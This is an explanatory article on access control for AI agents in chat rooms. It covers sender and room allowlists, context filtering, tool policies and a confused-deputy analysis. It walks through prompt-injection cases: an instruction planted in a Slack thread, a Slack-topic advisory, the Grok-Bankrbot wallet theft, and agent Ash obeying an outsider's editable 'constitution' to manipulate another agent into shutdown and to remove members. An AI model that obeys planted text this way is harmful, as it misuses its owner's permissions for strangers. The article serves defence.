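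When the model calls a tool, the call must include the identifier of the latest verified message. aiAuthZ looks up the sender's role and checks whether it permits the tool and the details of the call, such as the file or the recipient. In Case 8, the impostor could have copied Chris's name but couldn't have signed as him, so aiAuthZ would have refused to run the owner's tools whatever the model concluded.

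#### Fifteen models with and without the check

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*. He ran each scenario five times and counted it as a failure if any run produced a dangerous tool call, so the results don't give the chance that a single request succeeds.

| Scenarios with a dangerous call | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | Fable 5 |
| 2 of 8 | MiniMax M3, MiMo V2.5 Pro, GLM 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonnet 5 |
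| 3 of 8 | GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| 4 of 8 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 |
| 5 of 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 3 of 4 (incomplete test) | Qwen3 Max |

More expensive models weren't reliably more careful. Opus 4.8, the most expensive, cost about 22 times as much per scenario as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cheapest, but made dangerous calls in only one fewer scenario. A separate classifier that screens for harmful text flagged only four of the eight attacks, because the attacks read like ordinary requests.

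Some models also became more likely to follow planted instructions as the context grew. When Kodathala buried an instruction to leak data in a log of about 500 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to follow it. When the log was 4,000 tokens or longer, the model attempted the leak every time.

With aiAuthZ in place, none of the dangerous calls in the 15-model test reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows directly from a policy that denies those tools to non-owners. The result is still useful because it doesn't depend on the model. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds.

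His comparison on nine cases from *Agents of Chaos* is a better test of the identity check. aiAuthZ blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the details of each call blocked four. In the other five, somebody posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner also needs, such as the shell. A program that doesn't check who is asking has to allow that tool for both the owner and the impostor, or deny it to both.

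The models themselves did better when Kodathala reconstructed the original cases and gave each one to six models. Only one model made the dangerous call in the impersonation case. Across the seven cases about authorization, the models made the dangerous call in six of 42 combinations of model and case. Some of these models may be more careful than Ash was, but a reconstruction also gives the attacker fewer chances to keep trying until something works, which is how the researchers found the new-room trick.

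#### A legitimate payment refused

Kodathala also used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can redirect a model while it does tasks in a simulated bank. He permitted payments only to known payees. aiAuthZ blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. Both models he tested completed 80% of ordinary tasks, down from 100%.

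Even without aiAuthZ, neither model completed an attacker's goal, so this benchmark shows its drawback more clearly than its benefit. The signatures didn't help here either, because the planted text took effect through the genuine user's session, so the blocking came from the list of payees.

All of these results come from one person, Kodathala, testing his own system. He wrote the policy, adapted the scenarios and reimplemented the rival designs instead of running their code. In a live test with OpenClaw, aiAuthZ refused a shell command from a non-owner, but Kodathala didn't attempt a full destructive attack. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works as described, but weaker evidence of how it would perform against attackers who had studied it.

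aiAuthZ may also fail to protect an owner who leaves the agent's built-in tools enabled. When Kodathala did this, the model used those tools and bypassed aiAuthZ. An OpenClaw owner would have to disable the agent's own shell, file and web tools, or at least make sure they can't reach anything important.

Chat platforms add another difficulty because their ordinary apps don't sign messages with the user's own key. On Discord, another program would probably have to read Marta's Discord ID and sign for her. This would still take the decision away from the model, but a thief using Marta's account would get her permissions, as with an allowlist.

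### What the model can notice

A model may detect that a permitted person has started to behave strangely, which a list of IDs can't do. Natalie began by talking with the agent Doug about research, then asked it for directory listings. When she later asked it to move a file, Doug connected the requests and described the pattern to Mira as social engineering, which means manipulating a person (or here an agent) to get access.

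Mira, which had complied with the same requests, replied that it would stop. But Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in its memory files, so the policy may not have applied in later conversations.

Jarvis also refused a request that a check on the sender alone would have let through. It had wrongly given Aditya private emails, and he then asked it to correct a bank account number by editing the stored messages directly. Jarvis declined despite several attempts to persuade it, which kept him from altering the emails.

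Models are less dependable at judging whether an account still belongs to its owner. In Case 15, a researcher called Gabriele emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be Andy and warning that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the story. To make sure, they asked on Discord, and Andy's account replied that he was still himself, but a thief in control of the account would have given the same answer. The agents also dismissed every other form of proof Gabriele offered, so if Andy really had lost his account, he could not have convinced them.

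It is sensible to let the model refuse requests but never admit people. A sender the program has rejected should not be able to get in by persuading the model. The model can still decline a strange request from an accepted sender and alert the owner, preferably somewhere that the suspicious account can't read or reply.

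## Who can influence the bot in an allowlisted room?

Anyone who can post in an allowlisted room can influence the bot there, even if the owner lets only a few listed people trigger it. An unlisted member's messages can still enter the bot's context when a listed member asks a question. People who can edit the room's name or description can influence the bot without posting, because a bot may read those too.

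### Who controls the membership

Suppose the owner allowlists a Slack room called #releases without restricting senders. Marta and Tomas use the room to prepare software releases. While they are its only members, allowlisting the room admits the same two people as allowlisting their IDs would. If Tomas adds a contractor, the contractor can use the bot too, without anyone changing the bot's configuration or asking the owner.

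Administrators can usually add anyone to a room, and in many workspaces ordinary members can too. Anyone with an invitation link can do the same. Companies also create guest accounts for contractors and clients. Guests can see only some of the rooms, but a guest who mentions the bot in an allowlisted room triggers it just as an employee would.

Two companies can also share a Slack room. Each manages its own staff there, so an administrator at the partner company may be able to let in a whole department.

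A bridge is a program that brings in people from another platform by copying messages between, say, a Discord room and a Matrix room. Some bridges post everything through one account, so every copied message carries the same sender ID. If the owner puts that ID on a sender allowlist, everybody on the other side of the bridge can use the bot. Other bridges create an account for each remote person, so the owner can tell people apart, but only if the bridge identifies them correctly.

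On WhatsApp, OpenClaw works through its owner's account rather than a separate bot account, so anyone who adds the owner to a group also adds the bot. This is a good reason to have a room list, and by default OpenClaw doesn't answer in groups the owner hasn't listed.

OpenClaw advises owners to decide who can trigger the bot based on a room's membership rather than its type. It considers it normal to let every member trigger the bot in a private room of trusted colleagues, friends or family. For rooms where strangers can join or post, it recommends sender allowlists or mention gating, though only a sender allowlist would keep those strangers from using the bot.

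According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a few workspace platforms, such as ClickClack, trust everyone in the workspace by default. On Signal, the list of people who may trigger the bot in groups also accepts group IDs, so an entry that looks like one person can cover a whole group.

### A sender list that follows a room

OpenClaw's audience groups base permission to send the bot direct messages on who can view a chosen Discord room. OpenClaw suggests this for teams that already use a room such as #on-call to track their members.

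The program checks each sender's access when a message arrives. If an administrator adds Lena to #on-call on Monday morning, she can write to the bot immediately. When her week ends and the administrator removes her, the program rejects her next message. With a list of IDs, the owner would have to remember to add and remove her ID, and people tend to forget the removal because nobody complains about having too much access.

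But the program checks whether Lena can view the room, not whether she is on the team. If an administrator makes #maintainers readable by the whole server so that users can follow the project's decisions, every user can send the bot direct messages. The administrator may not know that access to the room also controls who can message the bot. Discord's permission rules let server administrators view every room, so they can message the bot too.

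Joining an audience group doesn't make someone an owner or grant tool permissions, but it can let them use slash commands unless the owner has written a separate list for those commands.

### Why Anthropic tells developers to check the sender

Anthropic wants Claude Code plugins to check the sender's ID. If they checked only the room's ID, anyone in an allowlisted group could inject messages into the session. That session belongs to one person, and Claude may be editing files on that person's computer.

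The advice matters even more for plugins that relay permission prompts. When Claude needs permission to run a command, such a plugin can post the request to the chat with a five-letter code. The user replies with "yes" or "no" and the code. Claude Code accepts an answer only if the code belongs to an open request, but the code doesn't identify who is answering. If the plugin posts the request in a room, every member can read the code and could answer unless the plugin checks the sender. Anthropic's sample program does this check before it looks for an answer in the message.

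The sample program also passes Claude only the accepted message and the ID of its chat. Claude doesn't see other members' messages unless the user copies them in. This is safer, but if the user asks whether Tomas is right, Claude can't tell what Tomas said.

Anthropic's advice suits a personal session better than a department-wide help bot, whose owner wants to admit people without listing each one. The owner of such a bot could still let everyone in the room ask questions and restrict anything more dangerous to named senders.

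### Triggering the bot and being read by it

Suppose the owner of the bot in #releases adds a sender list with only Marta and Tomas on it. Rex, a contractor with a guest account, can post in the room but can't trigger the bot. His words can still reach the model in several ways.

The room history that OpenClaw adds to the context can include an unlisted person's messages. One of its example configurations limits this history to 50 messages, and the owner can turn it off by setting the limit to zero. In a thread, OpenClaw may also fetch earlier messages from the platform. If a listed person replies to a message, it can include the text they replied to. It can also include details of forwarded messages.

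OpenClaw's lists don't filter any of this by default. According to an earlier version of the documentation, the default favors normal chat behavior. A block that only stops Rex from starting the bot would still let his words reach it.

#### A summary with an instruction in it

Tomas starts a thread in #releases to report that the new version won't install. Rex correctly answers that a security certificate has expired, but adds a sentence telling the bot to post the project's private deployment settings. Tomas fixes the certificate and writes, "That was it, thanks." An hour later, Marta opens the thread, mentions the bot and asks for a summary.

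The program finds Marta's ID on the sender list and #releases on the room list, and both checks are correct. It then adds the thread's earlier messages to the context with her request and starts the model. The context now contains Marta's request and a sentence from Rex that is worded like one.

If the model treats Rex's sentence as part of the material to summarize, Marta gets a useful answer, which might mention that Rex asked for the settings. If the model follows the sentence instead, it calls a tool to read the settings. OpenClaw chooses which tools are available based on who triggered the run, regardless of who else's words are in the context, so the model acts on Rex's instruction with Marta's permissions.

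The bot then posts its answer in the thread, where Rex can read it. He only needed someone on the sender list to ask the bot about a thread he had written in. He didn't need Marta's account or a place on the list himself.

The program could detect that Rex had written part of the context, but his ID didn't show which of his sentences was a problem, so the program would have to leave out his useful explanation as well.

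### What filtering removes

OpenClaw's `contextVisibility` setting lets the owner filter the context by sender. The owner can apply it to all platforms, one platform or one account. The table shows what each of the setting's options would do with Marta's request if only she and Tomas were on the sender list.

| Setting | What the model receives from the thread | Effect on the summary |
|---|---|---|
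| `all` (default) | Everything Tomas and Rex wrote | Complete, but the model also reads Rex's instruction |
| `allowlist` | Only Tomas's messages | The model learns that the installation failed and that something fixed it, but not what |
| `allowlist_quote` | Tomas's messages, plus Rex's if Marta's request is a reply to it | Complete if she replied to Rex's message, but his instruction comes back with it |

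Under `allowlist`, the model receives a fault report followed by "That was it, thanks." A less careful model might guess the cause instead of reporting that it is missing, and Marta would have no reason to suspect that the program had removed the answer.

The filter could also hide a warning. If Rex had written that a proposed repair would delete the customer database, the model wouldn't see his message and could recommend the repair because Tomas had suggested it and nobody on the list had objected. Filtering blocks some harmful instructions but can also make the bot's advice worse, particularly in a room where unlisted people know more than listed ones.

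The third option is a compromise for cases where a listed person asks about one particular message. Marta can reply to Rex's message and ask whether he is right, and the model will have his message to assess. But she may miss an instruction in a long message, so her quoting it isn't a reliable safety check.

Filtering by sender also fails when an allowed sender repeats what someone else wrote. If Tomas copies Rex's whole message into his own, the program attributes the text to Tomas and keeps it. The filter probably removes little in a room where any member may trigger the bot, because it checks senders against the same lists used for triggering, and every member passes.

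Filtering does the most harm in a public help room, since most of the useful questions there come from strangers. I would leave the full context on in that room and give the bot few or no tools. In #releases, where the bot can access private settings, `allowlist` is the better choice. Marta can read the thread herself when a summary seems incomplete.

If someone reports that the model can read unlisted people's messages, OpenClaw classifies the report as a suggestion for hardening the system. To count as a security vulnerability, the report must also show that someone got around a boundary the program is supposed to enforce. This is consistent with the documented default, but it leaves owners responsible for learning that a sender allowlist doesn't control what the model reads by default, which isn't apparent from the list itself.

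### Instructions in a room's description

Slack displays a short topic and a description for each room. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24764 Detail* (2026), OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.2 put this text in the system prompt when connected to Slack. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation and normally gives more weight than ordinary messages. Version 2026.2.3 fixed the problem.

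The flaw, GHSA-782p, gave text from the room more authority than the request that triggered the bot. Someone allowed to edit the topic of #releases could have written an instruction there, and the model would have received it as part of its standing rules. The sender allowlist wouldn't have stopped this, because the admission check applies to incoming messages, not to the room's topic. The instruction could also have affected every later run in the room until someone changed the topic back.

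The published descriptions differ on how serious this flaw was. The title in GCVE's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, calls it "Remote Code Execution," meaning that an outsider could run programs on the owner's computer. The text below the title makes a narrower claim, that the flaw could lead to unintended tool use and data exposure, and only where the owner has enabled tools. OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) rates the flaw 3.7, or low, assuming that an attack would be difficult, need some action by another user and do limited damage.

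The title describes the worst case, but the score of 3.7 fits a mild one. That score seems fair for a bot that only answers questions but too low for one that can run any command on its owner's computer, because the damage would then depend on what the model could be persuaded to do.

Suwansathit and colleagues count GHSA-782p among four advisories in which text reached the model through a channel that developers had thought carried only information. The other three involved error logs, link names and file paths, which can carry text from people outside the room. A room's topic is harmless in ordinary software, which only displays it, but it may work as an instruction when a program passes it to a language model.

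OpenClaw now marks group names and members' names as untrusted information and keeps them separate from the system instructions. Members' names need this because people choose them freely and can write a whole sentence as a name. The marking should help the model recognize such text as data, but the text is still part of the model's input.

The earlier flaw in how OpenClaw handled Slack's buttons and forms also let people put text into a conversation. According to GitLab's *GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr* (2026), an unauthorized member could add a system event, a notice that the program normally generates itself, to a session already in progress, without having to start their own.

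### Equal access for unequal members

Claude Tag, an Anthropic product in public beta, puts Claude in a company's Slack workspace. In a shared room, Claude works through service accounts, which belong to the organization rather than to any employee. In a one-to-one direct message with someone who has connected a Claude account, it uses that person's account and connections to other services.

| | Shared room | Group direct message | One-to-one direct message |
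|---|---|---|---|
| Whose access Claude uses | The organization's service accounts | The organization's service accounts | The person's own account |
| Who pays | The organization | The organization | The person's seat in the organization's plan |
| Who can read the answer | Everyone in the room | Everyone in the group | That person |

Anthropic lets an administrator decide which services Claude can use in each room, so Claude may be able to do more in a room for platform engineers than in one for the whole company. According to Anthropic, what Claude can do in a room is the same no matter who asks.

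Suppose only the finance staff at a company may use its sales database. An administrator connects the database to #sales-review, which has a designer as a member. The designer can't log in to the database but can ask Claude for last month's figures, and the database returns them because the service account Claude uses has permission. The finance director is allowed to see those figures but can't get them from Claude in a general room with no connection to the database.

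The administrator should therefore connect a room only to information that every member is allowed to see, including anyone who might join later. In a large room, this can leave Claude with little useful information. The administrator could create a smaller room for finance staff instead, but someone would have to keep its membership accurate.

When a task in a shared room needs more access, a member can also let Anthropic's Claude use their personal connections for that one task. Claude asks first, works with that member's permissions and records the work under their name. Requests from other people in the same thread still use only the room's access.

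Anthropic has also designed Claude to take instructions during such a task only from the person who gave it the task, and to treat what others post as information. If this depends on the model's judgment, it has the same weakness as the summary in #releases. The limit on other people's requests is more dependable if the program enforces it, but it wouldn't stop someone else's post from changing what Claude does with the permissions of the person who gave it the task.

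The database's log records everything Claude did in shared rooms under a service account that the security team can recognize. But the log may not show that the designer made the request, so an investigator would also have to find the Slack thread. On GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, Claude's proposed changes link back to the thread, so it is easier to find.

### What the whole room can read

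The finance director has permission to see the sales figures, but if the director asks for them in #sales-review, the designer sees them too. Checking the director's ID wouldn't prevent this leak, because the director is allowed to make the request. For tasks that use personal connections, Claude Tag can hold a result for the person to review before posting it.

By default, OpenClaw posts the bot's final answer to the room and hides detailed reports of tool use. Someone can turn these reports on for a session with the `/verbose` command. They help with debugging, but they may show the room file names or other details that the answer would have left out, so debugging in a private conversation is safer.

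A personal bot is riskier in a group because it may already have access to its owner's private information. Auth0, a company that sells login software, warns that such a bot might share its owner's calendar or notes with everyone present. It recommends a separate work bot with its own credentials and no access to personal accounts, files or memory. A separate bot is less convenient, but it can't reveal data from those personal sources.

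### Shared sessions and memory

By default, OpenClaw keeps a separate session for each room, so a conversation in #releases doesn't become part of the history in #help. The owner can instead connect a trusted room to the bot's main session, where direct messages normally go, so that the room and the owner's private conversation share one history. This setting doesn't change who may post in the room, so the owner needs to trust every member with whatever the direct messages contain.

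Direct messages to OpenClaw share one session by default, but OpenClaw can give each sender a separate one. Its security audit recommends this when it detects direct messages from several people.

In OpenClaw's setup for one bot that serves both private messages and public groups, the sessions are separate but share the same memory and workspace (the folder where the bot keeps its files). Something the bot records in a group conversation could therefore affect what it later tells its owner.

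According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, a bot with tools can also search and read other sessions, including other people's transcripts. This is the default for bots outside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. The sandbox limits which sessions a bot inside it can read, but it doesn't hide that bot's own transcripts from bots outside. Tomas could therefore ask the bot in #releases what Marta had discussed with it, and the bot could look up the answer even if their sessions were separate.

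GitLab lists an advisory warning that users of a shared bot could see each other's transcripts. The advisory applies only where the users don't fully trust each other. OpenClaw now treats access across sessions as intended, because it supports each installation only for one person or a group of people who trust each other. Owners can restrict this access, but OpenClaw recommends separate installations, preferably on separate machines, for people who might attack one another.

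The bot may also carry information out of a room. By default, an OpenClaw bot with the messaging tool may send messages to other rooms and even other platforms. A member of a small allowlisted room could ask it to post something in a larger room where that member has no account. Owners can restrict its messages to the current conversation, which seems sensible for any room with guests.

### When a room list is the better choice

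A room allowlist works well when a team already keeps the room's membership up to date. With 40 people on both Slack and Discord, a sender allowlist needs 80 IDs, and somebody has to edit it whenever a person changes teams. A room allowlist may need only two entries. New employees get access to the bot when they join the room and lose it when an administrator removes them from the room.

The room list's advantage is smaller when someone leaves the company, because once the company closes their account, a stranger can't use it to reach the bot under either kind of list. The room list saves more work when people change jobs within the company, because their IDs remain valid and might otherwise stay on the old team's sender list for years.

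Using the bot in a shared room also lets colleagues see what people ask it. If Rex asks the bot in #help for its owner's passwords, another member may notice and tell the owner. Probably nobody would see the same request in a direct message unless the owner read the logs. Other members can also correct a wrong answer before somebody relies on it, and a good answer may save several people from asking the same question.

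Colleagues can't be the only safeguard, since the bot may finish a request sent at three in the morning before anyone else wakes up. In a busy room, people may also miss an instruction, especially in a long thread. Depending on the platform's settings, the person who wrote it may be able to edit or delete it afterward. The owner should keep the bot's own record of requests and tool use where room members can't change it.

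For #help, I would allow every member to ask questions but leave private files and command tools disconnected. For #releases, I would allowlist both the room and the user IDs of Marta and Tomas, filter the context by sender, and turn off access to other sessions. Whoever manages the room should also know that anyone they add gains a way to get text to the bot, even if that person isn't on the sender list.

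## What happens when an outsider's words arrive by another route?

An outsider who can't post in any of the bot's rooms can still get text to it through someone who can. If Marta asks the bot to summarize a supplier's web page, the program finds her ID on the list and starts the model. The check is correct, because Marta sent the request. But the model then reads the page, and if it follows an instruction there, it acts for the supplier with Marta's permissions.

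### The confused deputy

A program in this position is a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also collected usage statistics for Tymshare, so the company let it write to any file in the directory that held the statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the notes. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

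Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler couldn't block writes to other directories, because customers had good reasons to write there. Blocking only Tymshare's directory would obstruct people who had legitimate access to it. Blocking the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever the company added one. The code had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

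According to Hardy, the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to specify which to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and an ordinary customer had none for the billing records.

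Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access lists don't solve the problem. A list can establish that the compiler may write to the billing file, but not on whose behalf it is writing. Similarly, a sender allowlist can confirm that Marta may use the bot, but not whether a particular tool call was her idea or the supplier's.

The comparison has limits. The compiler followed fixed code, whereas a model may notice a suspicious instruction and refuse it. Capabilities are also harder to apply when the request is vague. Marta can easily grant access to one file, but "sort out my email" requires access to a whole mailbox, including messages from strangers.

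### Grok and Bankrbot

In May 2026, an outsider used one chat bot's authority to take money through another. Bankrbot creates and transfers crypto tokens when people ask it to in posts on X. It sets up a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an X account, so it had a wallet too. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's team as saying that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet.

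The wallet held money because, in March 2025, a user had asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), Bankrbot created it, and Grok's wallet received a share of the trading fees. According to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), fees from DRB and 16 later tokens passed half a million dollars within a week.

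Before the theft in 2026, the attacker widened the wallet's privileges by sending it a Bankr Club Membership, a token that works as a membership card. BeInCrypto reports that this activated Bankr's full transfer tools. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* also links the membership to wider transfer privileges but doesn't treat it as the whole explanation. Something similar had happened in 2025, when Grok's wallet lacked the Bankr tokens then required to create a new token and someone from the Bankr community sent them.

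On May 4, the attacker posted a disguised payment instruction on X and got Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply contained the instruction in plain English and tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from Grok's account and sent three billion DRB to the attacker's wallet. The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. The original post had disappeared before CryptoSlate could examine it, so exactly what Grok read is less certain than the transfer.

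OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives $200,000, and BeInCrypto puts the tokens' value at about $174,000 when they moved. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds had come back and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. The remaining 20% would be worth $30,000 to $40,000 at those estimates.

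Some reports described the retained tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group that disputed Bankr's account, called the incident theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

In Hardy's terms, Grok was the deputy. Like Tymshare's operating system, Bankrbot checked that the account had permission and carried out the request. The attacker didn't need to know Grok's password or copy its name. Comparing stable IDs would not have stopped the command, because Grok's account really had posted it.

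### The block that Bankr lost

Bankr once had a rule that would have prevented this. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) recounts that on March 7, 2025, the day Bankrbot created DRB, a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH (ether, another cryptocurrency) in trading fees. Bankr's founder then announced that Bankrbot would stop responding to Grok, to protect its future fees. He told The Block that Grok wasn't built to manage a wallet responsibly.

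After the 2026 theft, 0xDeployer confirmed that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored Grok's replies. He said this block was meant to prevent one language model from passing injected instructions to another. According to CryptoSlate, the developers didn't carry the block into the latest rewrite of the agent. They have since added a stronger one.

This comes close to a before-and-after test of an identity block between bots. Without the block, Grok's wallet lost money in March 2025, and it lost much more after the rewrite. The published accounts include no similar loss while the block was in force, even though the wallet held enough to attract thieves. The evidence is incomplete, since Bankr's statements don't include the date of the rewrite or the number of people who tried to steal from the wallet in the meantime. Still, it seems safe to conclude that the block worked, because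 a program that ignores every reply from Grok will also ignore a manipulated one.

Blocking worked better here than it would against Rex, who can replace a blocked account for a few cents. The attacker needed Grok's account in particular, because the wallet belonged to it and a new account's wallet would have been empty.

The block failed because the developers lost the rule during a rewrite. A test that sent a harmless command from Grok's account and checked that Bankrbot ignored it would have caught the mistake immediately. No ordinary user would have complained that Bankrbot was answering Grok again.

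Bankr also offers a setting that stops it from acting on replies on X, but each account's controller has to turn it on. The setting probably would not have protected Grok's wallet, because according to 0xDeployer nobody at xAI administered it, and an account that nobody manages needs protection that is on by default.

### Messages from other bots

Adding a bot to a sender allowlist is more like listing a room than a person, because anyone who can influence that bot's posts gets a way to send requests to your bot. Suppose Marta's team lists a bot that announces new bug reports in #releases. The announcements include each report's title, and anyone can file a report. A stranger who has never joined the server can then write part of a message that passes the sender check.

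An owner should therefore ask who can get the other bot to post and how much of the wording they control. A bot that posts only "build passed" or "build failed" carries little risk. One that translates, summarizes or repeats what strangers write can pass on almost anything, as Grok did.

OpenClaw's rules for other bots vary by platform. According to its *Bot loop protection* page, OpenClaw accepts other bots' messages by default on Discord, Slack and Mattermost, subject to the usual mention and access rules. An owner can set `allowBots` to false to stop bots from triggering runs. But another published version of the page describes accepting bots as something to enable, so setting `allowBots` explicitly is safer than relying on the default. Telegram has no such setting, and OpenClaw checks bots there the same way it checks people.

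As with people, stopping a bot from triggering a run doesn't necessarily hide its messages from the model.

OpenClaw's loop protection is for bots that keep triggering each other. It counts the messages two bots exchange within a sliding time window and pauses them if they exceed a limit, though slower exchanges continue. It wouldn't have stopped the theft from Grok's wallet, which took only one reply.

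### Forwarded messages, files and web pages

People relay outsiders' words too, usually without meaning any harm. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* gives the example of a "Good morning" message forwarded on WhatsApp or Signal that contains a harmful instruction. The person who forwarded it may be a close relative on the allowlist, even though anyone could have written it.

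Reading the material first doesn't always help. As Palo Alto Networks points out, a web page's code can contain instructions that a browser doesn't display. Marta could therefore read the supplier's whole page, find nothing odd and send the bot a link. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a web page that made Grok leak a user's personal data when the user asked for a summary.

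When messages are forwarded automatically, no person has a chance to notice something suspicious before the bot receives it. In the OpenClaw user thread *Prompt Injection via Telegram pipeline*, an owner found suspicious text arriving through a connection that forwarded emails to the bot through Telegram. The reply warned that forwarded messages could carry injected instructions "even from a trusted sender". If a bot accepts everything from such a connection, anyone who knows the email address can send text to the bot.

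The program can label a forwarded message with its original author, when the platform supplies one, and mark the contents of a page or file as outside material, much as OpenClaw does with group names. But it still can't determine which of a document's instructions Marta wants the bot to follow. If she asks the bot to install software using the supplier's guide, she wants it to follow the guide's instructions even though they come from outside.

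### An agent with a constitution

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues describe researchers' attempts to break OpenClaw agents on Discord. In Case 10, an outsider kept changing text after an agent named Ash had accepted it. Negev, who wasn't Ash's owner, had proposed that they write a "constitution" together, with rules for how Ash should manage the Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub Gist, a text-sharing service, where Negev could still edit it.

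Negev then added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. On the Agents' Security Test Day, the constitution required Ash to make other agents shut down. When Negev asked Ash which day it was and reminded it to check the constitution, Ash emailed the agent Flux to try to manipulate it into shutting down. On another holiday, Ash could send professional emails on request without permission.

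Negev also put a list of banned members in the document, with alleged reasons such as violence or privacy violations. When Negev asked Ash to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including Natalie Shapira. A bot that can remove people can change who is in an allowlisted room, so whoever controls the bot's rules may also control who can use it.

When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link and explained it, though nobody had told it to. If another agent had saved the link, Negev could still have influenced that agent after Ash's memory was corrected.

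The agents in the study resisted some planted instructions. In Case 12, a researcher called Sam tried to get an agent to spread harmful instructions to others, using disguised text, an image and false claims of administrator authority. The agent refused every attempt, including more than 14 variations on the false claims. Sam's requests looked like attacks, whereas Negev's rules were in a document that Ash had helped to write. That may explain why Ash accepted the rules, but two cases with different requests aren't enough to prove it.

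#### Could the influence have survived a block?

A sender allowlist containing only Ash's owner would have stopped Negev from proposing the constitution on Discord. Blocking Negev after Ash had saved the link would have been much less effective, because edits to the document happened on GitHub and never passed through the program that checked Discord messages.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test this, and Negev was still able to remind Ash on Discord about the holidays. But an innocent person on the allowlist could have given Ash the same reminder. If the owner had asked Ash to check the server's rules, Ash could have opened the link and read whatever Negev had written there since the block.

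OpenClaw can also start the model when nobody has sent a message. By default, it does this every 30 minutes and tells the agent to follow a checklist stored in a file. Agents can also have tasks scheduled for particular times. If an outsider's instruction got into the checklist or a scheduled task, the agent could follow it again without an admission check. This risk is plausible, but the researchers didn't observe it. In the study, scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the agents rarely used these features on their own initiative.

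### What to check after blocking someone

Blocking a person stops new messages from their account but doesn't delete what the bot saved from the old ones. Before OpenClaw condenses a long conversation, it prompts the bot to save important information. An outsider's claim can therefore end up in long-term memory even if nobody asked the bot to remember it.

| What may remain | Why a block doesn't remove it | What the owner can do |
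|---|---|---|
| Notes in memory | The model may read them while working for somebody else | Compare the files with a copy from before the person first wrote |
| Changes to the bot's instructions | The program loads them on every run | Restore a version the owner has read |
| Links to outside documents | The person may still be able to edit the document | Delete the link or save an approved copy of the text |
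| Scheduled tasks and checklists | They can start the model without a message | Check every entry and remove any the owner doesn't recognize |
| Information given to other bots | Each bot has its own memory | Ask their owners to check too |
| Extra permissions | They belong to the bot's account, not to the person who arranged them | Compare the bot's permissions with what it needs |

Searching the memory for Negev's name might not have been enough, because a rule in a shared document doesn't have to mention its author. OpenClaw's dated memory logs can help an owner find what the bot recorded while the person had access. But the bot can alter those logs too, so a backup it can't access is better evidence.

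Restoring an old backup is quicker than checking each note, but it loses everything useful the bot has learned since the backup was made. That may be a small loss for a bot that answers questions in #help, but the owner of a bot that has tracked a project for months may prefer to review the changes individually. Either way, the owner should pause scheduled tasks first, or the bot may act on an old instruction before the cleanup is finished.

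## What limits the damage once a sender is admitted?

Suppose Lena joins Marta's team and the owner adds her to the sender allowlist so that she can ask about release dates. The bot can also delete release files, and the allowlist doesn't stop Lena from asking it to do that. The owner needs other controls to limit what the bot may do for her.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, access groups, which are reusable sender lists, are "allowlist aliases, not roles" and don't grant tool permissions by themselves. They don't remove any either, so Lena can use whatever tools the bot has unless the owner restricts them elsewhere.

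Developers have also confused admitting a sender with authorizing that sender to run commands. GitLab lists a flaw in which OpenClaw treated every Slack direct message sender as authorized to run privileged slash commands if the owner had opened direct messages to everyone.

### Tool permissions

OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy* describes `toolsBySender`, a setting that restricts tools based on who triggered the run. The owner can give Marta's Discord ID the file tools and use an asterisk entry to deny commands and file changes to everyone else. If Lena then prompts the model to delete a file, it can't, because her run has no tool for deleting files.

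The program looks first for an entry with the sender's platform and ID, then for the ID alone, a phone number, a username, a display name and finally the asterisk. Entries based on names bring back the problem of copied names, and a person the owner restricted by name could escape the restriction by changing that name.

Denying tools one at a time is also easy to get wrong. In OpenClaw, denying `write` leaves `apply_patch` available, which also changes files. A short list of permitted tools is safer. An owner can enforce one for the whole installation with `gatewayPolicy`, which accepts only individual tool names and, for tools that do several things, individual actions. The list is somewhat tedious to configure, and each change requires a restart.

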